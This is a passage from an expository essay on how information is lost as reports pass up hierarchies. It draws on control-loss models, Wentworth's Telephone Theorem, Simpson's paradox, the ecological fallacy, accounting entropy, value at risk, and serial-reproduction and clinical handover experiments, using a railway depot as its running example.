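The optimum is finite whenever α is below 1, and it rises with α. In *Limits of Firm Size*, a survey of this literature, Canbäck (1997) stresses that Williamson did not need to assume that wages or materials become more expensive as a firm grows, because control loss alone stops the growth.

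But the firm size the model predicts depends heavily on α. With invented values of s = 5, β = 1.5 and P − r equal to three times the production wage, the best firm has four levels and 125 production workers when α = 0.8. It has seven levels and 15,625 production workers when α = 0.9, and fifteen levels and about six billion when α = 0.95. A firm's price would fall before it got near that size, but the model does not allow for this. Losses of 5% and 10% per step look similar to anyone inside an organisation, so the model is a convincing argument that a limit exists but is nearly useless for estimating it. Canbäck likewise concluded that the disadvantages of size are significant but that nobody had measured them coherently.

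### Whether every layer loses the same share

On the railway, the layers do not all lose the same share. The first two keep all 0.47 bits about whether there is a bad depot this week, but none are left by the board page. Averaging removes a fact all at once, and a second average of the same figures may remove nothing more. One could still calculate an average loss per layer, but it would not match the loss at any layer.

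The loss also depends on what is being passed on. In data from 2,363 questionnaires across 215 departments, control by output (judging people by measured results) passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Control by behaviour (watching how people do the work) showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. This evidence is about management styles, so it bears on reports only indirectly. Still, because a number is easier to pass on than a way of working, it counts against using a single α for everything a hierarchy transmits.

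Economists have also disputed whether losses multiply. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Marris and Mueller (1980) held that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain, and that effective monitoring could make them shrink. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a loss can only affect what has arrived correctly so far, and that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their first point is right for a message that either survives whole or does not, though the two rules give nearly the same result when the chain is short and each layer loses little. With a loss of 1% at each of four layers, multiplication gives a total loss of 3.9% and addition gives 4%. Their second point is weaker, because monitoring usually means that someone looks at the work again. This provides new evidence, which can repair a report without violating the data processing inequality.

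Calvo and Wellisz (1978) also challenged the fixed α. In their model, control loss across layers may limit a firm's size if employees know when they will be checked, but not if they can't tell when someone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even so, it's hard to see why α should stay the same whatever the supervisors do.

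Some models let α vary. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates Williamson's model for hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, and includes runs in which control gets worse from level to level. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let control change over time between one boss and one worker. The boss asks for information, the worker answers, and the boss bases her next question on the answer. Noise enters each message, so a poor answer leads to a less relevant question, which leads to a poorer answer. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods each, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at an unpredictable time. The other two collapsed in longer runs.

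That result depends on how the model relates the quality of the worker's answer to the quality of the question. In an earlier version, the answer's quality was proportional to the question's, and control went up and down without collapsing. The collapse appeared after the two researchers raised the quality of the question to the power 1.2, because they thought people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. They say the model proves nothing, and their conclusion that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable is a conjecture. The feedback is plausible, though, because a board that has read misleading pages for a year will ask worse questions about the next one. A model with a constant α cannot represent this effect.

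### The Telephone Theorem

According to AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, information disappears over a long enough chain of layers unless they pass it on almost perfectly. The theorem is named after the party game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. A player who is unsure whether she heard "dish" or "fish" still knows a good deal about the message, but after many such players, little is left of the words, although the message's length may come through.

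Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n layers. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit, so the loss at each layer shrinks towards zero. The limit is the amount of information about the original that survives however many layers are added. If it is zero, all the information is eventually lost.

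The second step works out what passing without loss requires. If Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ carry the same information about M₀, then neither adds anything to the other, so a reader with either of them should hold the same beliefs about M₀:

P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁).

A reader can calculate each side from one message alone. Some feature of the messages must therefore always be the same before and after the layer, and that feature contains all the surviving information. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. In the party game it could be the length of the message, if the players always preserved it. His example from physics is a box of gas. Collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same.

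A constant flip rate of 10% leads to the first outcome, because 0.8ⁿ goes to zero. If the flip rate instead halves at each layer, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the final error settles at about 17%, and some of the information survives however many layers there are. The theorem permits this because "perfectly" applies only to what the late layers do. Mistakes in the early layers may still leave the final reader unsure.

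One reader who worked through the proof called the mathematics close to a tautology. On his account, the theorem shows only that the best guess about M₀ needs no more than the probabilities it gives for M₀, and that a chain can't lose information forever. He still found the result interesting and the proof not trivial. His criticism of the theorem itself seems fair, since both steps follow quickly from the data processing inequality. Wentworth mainly adds the advice to look for the features that every layer of a long chain preserves. But the same reader pointed out that the theorem gives no method for finding them.

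He also doubted the treatment of slow convergence. The proof assumes that the information stops falling at some layer and is exactly constant from then on. In many chains it would approach its limit without ever reaching it, and he found no proof or precise statement for that case. Wentworth had partly anticipated this by allowing constraints that only become exact in the limit. As an example, Wentworth imagined cutting two new strings to match the length of one, then repeatedly replacing each string with two new ones cut to match it. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. No single string is reliable after many rounds, but the errors largely cancel in the average of all 2ⁿ strings after n rounds. The error of that average has standard deviation σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. The example shows that slow convergence can work as the theorem describes, but doesn't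 prove that it always does, and Wentworth left open whether every such case depends on averaging.

Another commenter objected that people often recover lost information. Someone who mishears a remark can ask about it a week later, and someone who loses an insight can have it again and write it down. This objection limits the theorem's use more than it refutes it. The proof requires each layer to include everything through which the past can affect the future, so if the inspectors' notes are still in a cupboard, they count as part of every layer. The theorem doesn't apply to the summaries alone if anybody can go back to the notes.

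For short chains, the most useful comment came from a reader who noted that information fades at every scale and suggested asking how far it travels instead of whether it reaches infinity. If a finding is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the information about it drops below half a bit at the second layer when each layer flips 10% of findings, but only at the thirteenth when each flips 1%. Most reporting chains are much shorter than thirteen layers. A chain of four delivers about 0.76 bits at the 1% error rate and 0.12 at the 10% rate, and neither result is close to "perfect" or "lost". Judging a four-layer chain therefore requires its error rates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

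The theorem does help in judging the facts that come through such a chain intact. A clerk can copy a total, a date or a wheelset's serial number exactly without understanding it, so these can pass through any number of offices. The inspector's suspicion about the lathe has to be reworded at each layer, and each clerk has to see why it matters. "Defect rate 1%, on target" would survive another hundred layers because it is easy to copy, so a director shouldn't take its survival as a sign that it was the most important thing the inspectors found.

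## What recording and adding up leave out

If an inspection form has boxes for a serial number, a tread depth and a defect code but no space for remarks, an inspector's suspicion about a lathe never enters the record. The calculations of loss so far all start from that record, so they don't count what the inspector couldn't write down. The step from event to raw record is also a layer, and it probably removes more than any later one.

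### The forest and the form

A form's purpose determines what it records. The political scientist James C. Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the foresters of late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, whose rulers wanted to know how much revenue their timber would bring in. In one method Scott describes, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one colour for each size class of tree. They hammered a nail of the right colour into every tree. Each man started with a known number of nails, so the foresters could count the trees in each class by subtracting the nails left over.

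The count suited the treasury well, but it left out fodder, fruit, resin, medicinal bark and game, and the villagers who lived off them. The foresters wanted what Scott calls *legibility*, the arrangement of people or things in a few standard categories so that a distant official can read, count and tax them.

The foresters then made the forest fit the categories by planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in even-aged rows. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later generations yielded less. Scott quotes a German forester's estimate that production dropped by 20 to 30%. The old forest's soil, insects, fungi and mixture of species had helped the timber grow, but nobody had counted them. Leaving something off a form can therefore damage even the quantity that the form records, though in this case the damage took about a century to show clearly.

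Scott adds that a new German word, *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), came into use for the worst cases. He appears to conflate two episodes. Von Detten (2010), in *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit*, dates the *Waldsterben* debate to 1981 and 1982, and notes that the German forest did not die as people then predicted. That alarm was mainly about air pollution. Scott's argument depends only on the fall in yield of the replanted spruce, for which there is separate evidence.

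### Hayek on local knowledge

The foresters could have added a sixth colour for resin, but the economist Friedrich Hayek claimed that some knowledge would not fit into any number of categories. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning by pointing to what people know about their own time and place, such as a machine that stands half idle, a colleague whose skill could be better used elsewhere, or a surplus that could cover an interruption in supplies. He wrote that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". To produce a statistic, an office has to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may determine the right decision. For example, a table that lists "15 spare wheelsets" doesn't help a depot that needs one tonight if all 15 are at the other end of the country.

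That reason alone doesn't seem to justify "by its nature", because a railway could now log the location and condition of every spare. Hayek's point about time is harder to answer, because circumstances change before head office can act on them, and the person on the spot may not realise that a fact is worth reporting until a decision depends on it. A longer form doesn't solve this. Hayek's remedy was to leave such decisions to the person on the spot.

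Hayek also warned about steady totals. Totals vary much less than the details behind them, and he attributed this to people's constant adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. He denied that it was mainly because random changes cancel out. A defect rate that stays at 1% may mean that little is happening at the depots, or that the foremen ring each other every morning to swap fitters and parts. In the second case, if the board takes the steady rate as a sign that the job is easy and dismisses some of the foremen, the rate could rise.

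Hayek approved of some summaries, above all prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price is nearly all the information they need for that decision. A manufacturer considering whether to redesign a product to avoid tin has more need to know the cause of the shortage, because the cause affects how long it will last.

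Unlike a defect rate, a price can reflect knowledge that nobody has written down. People who know something about tin move its price when they act on that knowledge by buying and selling, whereas an inspector's unwritten suspicion about a lathe has no effect on the defect rate.

### Why numbers travel

Nobody can compare depots without standard categories. The directors can compare the bad depot's 10% with 0.8% elsewhere only if all 50 depots define a defect the same way. If one depot counts every hairline crack and the others count only cracks longer than 5 mm, the difference may come entirely from the definitions. A rule that everyone ignores cracks below 5 mm discards facts at every depot, but it lets the directors compare the rest.

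Theodore Porter, a historian of science, describes quantitative objectivity on his university page as partly a form of standardisation, which uses rules to restrain the personal and subjective. He adds that effective quantification always takes administration as well as discovery. On the railway, someone has to issue the gauges, train the inspectors and check that they measure alike. Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that numbers succeed because they overcome distance, which suits them to "communication that goes beyond the boundaries of locality and community". An inspector's "feels rough to me" is useful to a colleague who knows how fussy that inspector is. A director 200 miles away can't interpret that remark, but can interpret a tread depth in millimetres.

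In Triple Canopy's interview *the greatest number*, Porter also connects rule-bound numbers with a kind of equality, because nobody gets special treatment. The interviewer raises a drawback that Porter had described in his book, the "moral distance" that quantitative methods encourage. Porter wrote that in the early twentieth century, well-off American philanthropists and social workers relied on statistics for their picture of people they had never met and, in many cases, had no wish to meet.

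Porter argues well for using standard boxes for comparison, but his argument doesn't show that the boxes record what matters most at any one depot. In *Quantification in the History of the Social Sciences* (2015), he stresses that people developed quantitative tools in close connection with the contexts in which they used them. A director who uses a figure for a new purpose therefore has to check whether its categories suit that purpose. Adding a line for remarks beside the standard boxes helps if somebody reads the remarks.

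### Simpson's paradox in 700 kidney operations

Adding up results can reverse a comparison even when every record is accurate. Charig and colleagues (1986), in the *British Medical Journal*, compared treatments for kidney stones, including open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture. The table gives the number of successful operations.

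| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| 2 cm or larger | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on small stones and better on large stones, but worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, a comparison that holds in every subgroup and reverses in the total. An overall rate is an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by how many cases fall in each subgroup:

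overall rate = (share of small stones × success on small) + (share of large stones × success on large).

Small stones, which are easier to treat, made up 77% of the puncture cases but only 25% of the open operations. If both treatments had been used on the mix of stones found among all 700 patients (51% small), and each had kept its own success rate for each stone size, open surgery would have succeeded in 83% of cases and the puncture in 78%, the reverse of the original totals.

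The figures don't prove that open surgery was better. The gap wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level in either size group, and most of the open operations were done in earlier years. But a manager who saw only the bottom row would have thought the puncture more successful, and nothing in that row would have suggested splitting the figures by size.

Splitting is not always right either. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment would hide most of the benefit, so the total gives the better answer. The same counts could arise in both situations, so the reader has to know how the cases came about to choose the right table. Here the stone's size was set before the surgeon chose a treatment, and it affected both the choice and the result, which is the usual reason to split.

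### The ecological fallacy

Group averages can also mislead readers about the people in the groups. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 United States census. He correlated illiteracy with being foreign-born and with being Black, first for individuals and then using the percentages in each state and each of nine regions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

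| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born | 0.12 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
| Black | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population had high literacy. For race, the averages showed the right direction but made a weak relation with illiteracy look almost perfect. Researchers later used the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups.

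Robinson's algebra separates the two relations. Let r be the correlation among individuals, r_B the correlation between the group averages (weighted by group size), and r_W the correlation within groups. Let η² be the share of a variable's variation that lies between groups, with subscripts x and y for the two variables. Then

r = η_x η_y r_B + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_W.

A table of averages gives r_B but no information about r_W. When people differ mostly from their own neighbours, both η values are small, so r_B has little weight and could take almost any value while r stays near zero.

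The same thing can happen on a railway. Suppose trainees fit 80% of the wheelsets at a depot with new lathes, where the defect rate is 1% for trainees and 0.5% for experienced fitters. At a depot with old lathes, trainees fit 20% of the wheelsets, and the defect rate is 4% for trainees and 2% for experienced fitters. The overall defect rates are 0.9% at the first depot and 2.4% at the second. A director might conclude from those averages that trainees do better work, even though their defect rate is twice that of experienced fitters at each depot.

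Figures for individuals can mislead too. Subramanian and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, went back to his data and objected that a single national correlation for individuals is also misleading. Robinson's 0.20 is an aggregate across states, and the relation between race and illiteracy differed a good deal from state to state, partly because of segregated schooling.

### Lev's measure of what merging loses

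Accountants preparing a balance sheet have to decide which items to merge. Baruch Lev (1968), in *The Aggregation Problem in Financial Statements*, proposed measuring, in bits, how much information is lost by merging them. Liang (2026), in *Three Entropy Measures of Double-Entry Bookkeeping Graph Classification Structure*, credits Lev and the economist Henri Theil with bringing entropy into the analysis of financial statements.

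The method treats each item's share of the total as a probability. Imagine picking one pound at random from a company's assets and asking which item it belongs to. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy is

H = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.485 bits.

If the accountant merges the last two items, the shares are 50% and 50%, and the entropy is 1 bit. Merging has lost 0.485 bits, about a third of the original. There is a shortcut for any merger, which *Accounting and Information Theory* (2022), a reader's notes on the approach, gives as

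loss = P_S × H_S.

P_S is the merged items' combined share of the total, and H_S is the entropy of the split between them. Here the two items make up half the total and divide it 60 to 40, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.971 = 0.485. The loss is largest when the merged items are big and nearly equal. If the reader wants to know which item a random pound belongs to, this is exactly the loss at a layer calculated earlier from the data processing inequality.

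*Accounting and Information Theory* also turns the formula into a procedure. The accountant lists the pairs of items that it would make sense to combine, merges them in order, starting with the smallest loss, and stops at a limit set beforehand. The company can express the limit as a percentage of the greatest possible loss, which is the loss from merging everything into one total. A reader who knows the limit has some idea of how much the merging removed.

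But the measure depends only on relative size, and few readers care which item a random pound belongs to. Suppose a company with £100 million in assets has lent £1 million to its own chairman and holds £1 million of office furniture. Merging these two items as "other assets" loses 0.02 bits, while merging £30 million of raw steel with £20 million of finished steel loses 0.485 bits, about 24 times as much. Yet an investor would almost certainly rather have the two kinds of steel combined than the chairman's loan hidden in "other assets".

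Bernhardt and Copeland (1970) soon criticised the approach in *Some Problems in Applying an Information Theory Approach to Accounting Aggregation*, published in the same journal as Lev's paper. More recently, Liang objected that very different transactions can leave a company with the same balances. A company that moved £10 million through a director's account and back within the month may end with the same balance sheet, and so the same entropy, as one that didn't. He therefore proposes an additional measure based on the flows between accounts.

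The idea still has some empirical support. Li, Liang and Zhang (2024), in *Revisiting Accounting Entropy*, calculated entropy measures from the balance sheets of a large sample of US public companies. These measures were associated with existing indirect measures of how much information was available about each firm, and they predicted how financial analysts divided their attention. So Lev's kind of measure captures something about the amount of detail in accounts. For a particular decision, a better measure is the harm from the mistakes that merging the items would cause.

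### What a threshold hides

Some figures give only a threshold. Banks use one of them, value at risk, to report how much they might lose in trading. The 99% value at risk is the smallest amount L for which the chance of losing more than L is at most 1%. It doesn't show how far losses could exceed L.

| Share of days | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | No loss | No loss |
| 4% | Lose £1 million | Lose £1 million |
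| 0.5% | Lose £2 million | Lose £500 million |
| 99% value at risk | £1 million | £1 million |

For both portfolios, the chance of losing any money is 4.5%, which is too high, and the chance of losing more than £1 million is 0.5%, which is low enough. L is therefore £1 million for both, and it would be the same if B lost £50 billion on its worst days. Any report that gives only which side of a line something falls on, such as a green status light, also leaves out how far from the line it is. This is true even if nobody with an interest in the result chooses the colour.

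With 250 trading days a year, B's disaster happens about five times in four years. A given year still has a 29% chance of passing without one, so an analyst who estimates the risk from the last twelve months of data may not find a difference between the portfolios either.

Regulators criticised both weaknesses after the financial crisis of 2008. The Turner Review, which Britain's Financial Services Authority published in March 2009, found a "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". It said that banks often estimated value at risk from short periods of data, such as a year, and that their models could badly understate the chance of extreme losses. In 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, listed the inability to capture "tail risk" among the weaknesses of value at risk.

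The committee's 2016 standard replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall as the basis for calculating how much capital banks need against market losses. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days. It is £1.2 million for A and £100.8 million for B, so a reader could tell them apart. The committee kept value at risk for checking banks' models against their results, because counting the days on which a loss exceeded a threshold is simple.

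Expected shortfall is also an average, so two portfolios can have the same expected shortfall but very different worst losses. Suppose a third portfolio differs from B only on the worst 0.5% of days, losing £999 million on half of them and £1 million on the other half. Its expected shortfall is also £100.8 million, but its worst loss is about twice B's. A bank that could survive losing £500 million but not £999 million would need to know about this difference.

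### Checks to run on an aggregate

A reader who receives "defect rate 1%" can first ask whether the depots differ by more than chance would explain. If every wheelset had the same 1% chance of a defect, the number at each depot would average 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With 20 defects at one depot, the standard deviation is at least 2.5, however the other 80 are spread. Adding that one figure, the standard deviation, to the board page would have given the directors a reason to ask for the regional table.

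The worst recorded case comes next, with its name and date. For losses, the reader also needs an estimate of the worst possible loss, because the records may cover only good years. An analyst has to work this out from what the organisation owns, owes or operates rather than from past data.

The reader can ask whether the comparison holds within each subgroup and whether the mix of cases differs, as it did with the kidney stones. It is best to choose the subgroups before looking at the results, because someone who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference even when there are no real ones.

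All of these checks rely on recorded figures, so they can't find anything the form had no box for. Liang gives the example of US accounting rules under which companies don't recognise certain unrealised gains and losses on some securities, so no analysis of the recognised balances would reveal them. To find such omissions, the reader has to look at the rules or the blank form, read what people have written under "other" and in the margins, and then ask someone who fills in the form what they wanted to write last month and couldn't. An inspector, for example, would probably mention that three bad wheelsets had come off the same lathe.

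## What people drop when they pass reports upward

Suppose the depot's form does have a line for remarks, and the inspector writes "third one this month off the same lathe". Several people could still drop the remark on its way up. A clerk may forget it before she fills in the sheet. A regional engineer may replace it with his own conclusion that the lathe is probably sound, and the manager who bought the lathe may prefer not to mention it. Psychologists have measured the forgetting, while economists and organisational researchers have mostly studied the other two kinds of loss.

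### Retelling from memory

In "Experiments on Remembering", a chapter of his book *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett used a method he called serial reproduction. One person reads a story or looks at a drawing and reproduces it from memory, a second person reproduces the first one's version, and so on. Bartlett thought that rumours, stories and designs reach their settled form through many such steps. His best-known material was a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", which his British participants gradually changed to fit their own culture. In another chain, a stylised Egyptian owl turned into a cat. Bartlett studied the kinds of change rather than the number of correct details, so he gives no rate of loss. Later experimenters found that a familiar urban legend survived five retellings better than Bartlett's story did, and that people recalled more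 for a strict audience.

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman measured how many details people drop when they pass on a description by word of mouth. They reported their experiments in a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), and in their book *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). Someone described a picture, giving about twenty details, to a participant who could not see it. That participant told a second one everything he could remember, the second told a third, and so on through six or seven people, who were all asked to be as accurate as possible. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers and police officers. In the 11 experiments behind their published curve, about 70% of the details were lost after five or six retellings, with the sharpest drop at the start. The last two versions in a chain were always the most alike, because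 by then the story was short enough to repeat by rote.

The details that survived were often minor. In one series, every participant passed on the unusual word "remonstrate". Participants also added explanations. One who received a muddled account of a subway scene decided there must have been an accident, and those after him accepted this and made more of it. A clerk could write "normal wear" on a depot sheet for the same reason, because a defect listed without a cause looks unfinished. When the participants were police officers, they centred the retelling on the policeman in the picture and took his side.

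Allport and Postman listed several ways their set-up differed from ordinary rumour. Listeners couldn't ask questions, and people gave about half as many details in front of an audience as without one. But the participants were trying to be accurate and retold the story immediately, so Allport and Postman expected real rumours to change more. Unlike the participants or people spreading rumours, an office clerk usually has the previous document in front of her, so she should forget much less than the participants did, though she still has to choose what to copy.

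Scholars later distorted the study itself. In more than half of the experiments with one picture, the final report put a razor in a Black man's hand, though the picture showed a white man holding it. Many writers cited this as proof that racial stereotypes make eyewitnesses misperceive events. Treadway and McCloskey objected in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), as they had in *Cite unseen* (1987), that this claim rests on inaccurate accounts of the study. The people who retold the scene had never seen the picture, so they were not eyewitnesses. Anyone citing the study could have learned this from the original paper, which had been in print for decades.

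### What the listener expects to hear

Many of these changes follow from a sensible way of dealing with unclear messages. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, ran a large online game in which each person repeated a recorded sentence for the next. They treat the listener as combining two things, how well each possible word fits the sound and how likely it was beforehand. In their example, someone hears a word after "I bought a" at a farmers' market. The sound fits "bear" perfectly (1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8), but "pear" was far more likely in advance (0.9 against 0.1). The probability of "pear" is therefore

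0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.88.

The listener reports "pear" and is usually right. But under certain conditions, a long enough chain of such listeners will report what they expected to hear, whatever the first speaker said.

Dropping uncertainty from a report can hide rare findings. Suppose a clerk takes inspection results over a poor telephone line and mishears "cracked" as "sound", or "sound" as "cracked", 10% of the time. Only 1% of wheelsets are cracked. When she hears "cracked", the chance of a crack is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. If she writes down whichever is more likely, she will write "sound" every time, and her sheet will be as useless as a report that just says "none". When she hears "cracked", she would do better to write "cracked?" so that someone else can check the wheelset.

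### Facts fade faster than tone

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tracked both the facts in a message and its general tone through 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second talked to a third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information in the transcripts and traced each one down the chains.

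In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the last, all three distorted. People further down the chain introduced seven new pieces, and two of those reached the end. Across all the chains, the chance of losing a piece was highest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per step. Personal anecdotes, side effects and other types of information disappeared at similar rates.

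These listeners could ask questions, unlike those in Allport and Postman's experiments, but most of the facts were still lost. One likely reason is that almost none of them had heard of triclosan, so they didn't know what to ask about.

The chains also lost different facts. On average, 53% of the pieces in one chain's first message were missing from another chain's first message. By the tenth message, the average was 87%. One chain had come to focus on breast-feeding, another on environmental damage and another on Greenpeace protests. If several depots reported the same fault to a board, their reports could diverge in the same way, and the board could conclude that it had several unrelated problems.

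Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. The curves fitted by Moussaïd and colleagues imply that the tenth position had about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to filter out more of the reassuring statements, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Their listeners then moved towards the tone of what they heard. In computer simulations of this process, even a neutral message in a neutral group sometimes became strongly positive or strongly negative, because small random changes amplified themselves.

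*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether going back to the sources would correct the tone. Fourteen chains of people wrote messages to one another, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, starting from four balanced documents. The nuclear messages became more negative along the chain, while the messages about food additives showed no significant trend. At the sixth position each chain split in two, with one writer seeing only the previous message and the other also receiving the four original documents.

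The originals made the writers more accurate. The rate of distorted statements was 20% with them and 61% without. But the nuclear messages were still more negative than the messages at the start of the chain, and Jagiello and Hills found no significant difference in tone between the two branches. They had only seven chains on nuclear energy, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, a director who reads an alarming summary and then asks to see the inspectors' notes may get her facts right but keep the summary's tone.

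### Twelve invented patients

Hospital doctors pass on facts as part of their job, and they know which ones matter. *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007, *Annals of the Royal College of Surgeons of England*) compared three methods by having doctors hand over 12 invented patients five times in a row and scoring how many facts survived. The last column of the table shows what would have remained after five handovers if each had lost the same share of facts as the first.

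| Method | Facts left after one handover | After five | After five at the first handover's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 33% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Speech, with the listener taking notes | 92% | 85.5% | 66% |
| Printed sheet with all the patients' details | – | 99% | – |

Doctors who relied on speech alone had lost almost all the facts by the fifth handover. Those who took notes lost 8% at the first handover but only about 2% at each of the next four, so a model that applied the first handover's loss rate to all five would have greatly overstated their total loss. The printed sheet did best because nobody had to rewrite it, although someone has to keep it up to date.

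The doctors lost important facts about as often as minor ones. So a reader can't assume that people along the chain kept the most important facts, even when they were trained to recognise them.

The study was small, with five doctors in a quiet room and none of the interruptions of a real ward. Its result for notes is the least secure, because *Pilot Study to Show the Loss of Important Data in Nursing Handover* (Pothier and colleagues, 2005) used the same design with nurses and found that only 31% of the data survived five handovers with note-taking. When the nurses relied on speech alone, all the data were lost after three handovers. When they used a typed sheet, very little was lost, as in the doctors' study. Both studies support giving people a written sheet, as structured handover programmes do, but they disagree widely on how well notes work.

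The loss came early in the doctors' handovers, the triclosan chains and Allport and Postman's retellings. People may get better at passing on a message as it shrinks, because a shorter message is easier to remember. Or some facts may be easier to lose than others and disappear first. Suppose half the facts have a 50% chance of surviving each step and the other half have a 98% chance. The first step loses 26% of the facts, but the fifth loses only 5% of those that reached it, even though people are no better at passing facts on.

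The explanations call for different remedies. If facts are lost because handovers are too long, doctors could hand over six patients at a time. If some facts are easily lost even in short handovers, that won't help much, and someone needs to find out which facts those are and give them their own boxes on the sheet. An experimenter could compare the explanations by starting some chains with half as many patients. In either case, testing only the last layer of a long chain would make the whole chain look much better than it is.

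### Uncertainty absorption

People also drop facts on purpose, because someone has asked them for a conclusion. They may do this without forgetting or hiding anything. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). It occurs when someone draws inferences from evidence and "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself, are then communicated". One of their examples is turning a stack of questionnaires into printed tables.

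Passing up a conclusion without the evidence behind it saves a lot of effort. If a metallurgist has spent a week deciding whether a crack is dangerous, the directors don't want to spend another week on it. It also helps departments work together. When the purchasing office, the workshops and the finance office all use the same forecast of next year's traffic, their plans are consistent, even if the forecast is poor.

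Readers can't combine conclusions properly when the probabilities behind them have been dropped. Suppose four depots each have a lathe of the same model, and the engineer at each depot puts the chance of a fault at 40%. Since a fault is less likely than not, each engineer reports "no fault found". Head office receives four reassuring reports, but if the faults are independent, the chance that at least one lathe is faulty is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

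Sending the probabilities would solve that problem, but they don't show whether two reports rest on the same evidence. Suppose two engineers examine the same lathe, of a type that is faulty 10% of the time, and each reports a 40% chance of a fault. If they looked at the same vibration record, the second report adds nothing and the chance is still 40%. If one looked at the vibration record and the other measured finished wheels, their evidence may be independent. If it is, each piece multiplies the odds of a fault by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, and together they raise the odds to 36:9, a chance of 80%. A manager with only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, so she needs at least a line on what each engineer examined.

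March and Simon pointed out that a reader in this position can do little to check the conclusion. She has to judge the person who drew it by what she knows of his competence and biases, which gives him power. Suppose that stopping a faulty lathe gains the railway 4 units and stopping a sound one loses it 1. Stopping a lathe is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. An engineer who writes "no fault found" when the chance is 40% has made the decision for the directors, and made it wrongly, perhaps without knowing how much the railway could lose from a fault.

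March and Simon thought that people could use this power consciously or unconsciously. They also expected more uncertainty absorption near the source when the evidence is complicated and the organisation lacks words to describe it. For example, only the people beside a lathe can interpret its vibrations. The most influential judgement in a chain may therefore come from someone junior whom the directors don't know.

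### Keeping quiet about bad news

In the triclosan chains, people passed on bad news more reliably than good news. Researchers who study organisations usually report the reverse. The results probably differ because nobody in the chains had made the triclosan or expected the listener to be upset or to blame the speaker.

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) tested a mild version of the problem in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*. Their participants took a telephone message asking another person to ring home about either good or bad news. They were less willing to tell him that the news was bad than that it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The participants hadn't caused the bad news and had no job to lose, so their reluctance can't have come from fear of punishment.

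People who hesitate to pass on bad news may feel uncomfortable themselves, or they may want to look suitably sorry. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987), in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, tried to separate these explanations by having people tell someone the result of a test. The tellers hesitated over a failing result when the other person could see them, but not when they were out of sight. On that evidence, a written report should suffer less from this reluctance than a meeting does. But managers sign their reports, and a manager writing about his own depot has much more at stake than a stranger passing on a telephone message.

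### Biased reports on software projects

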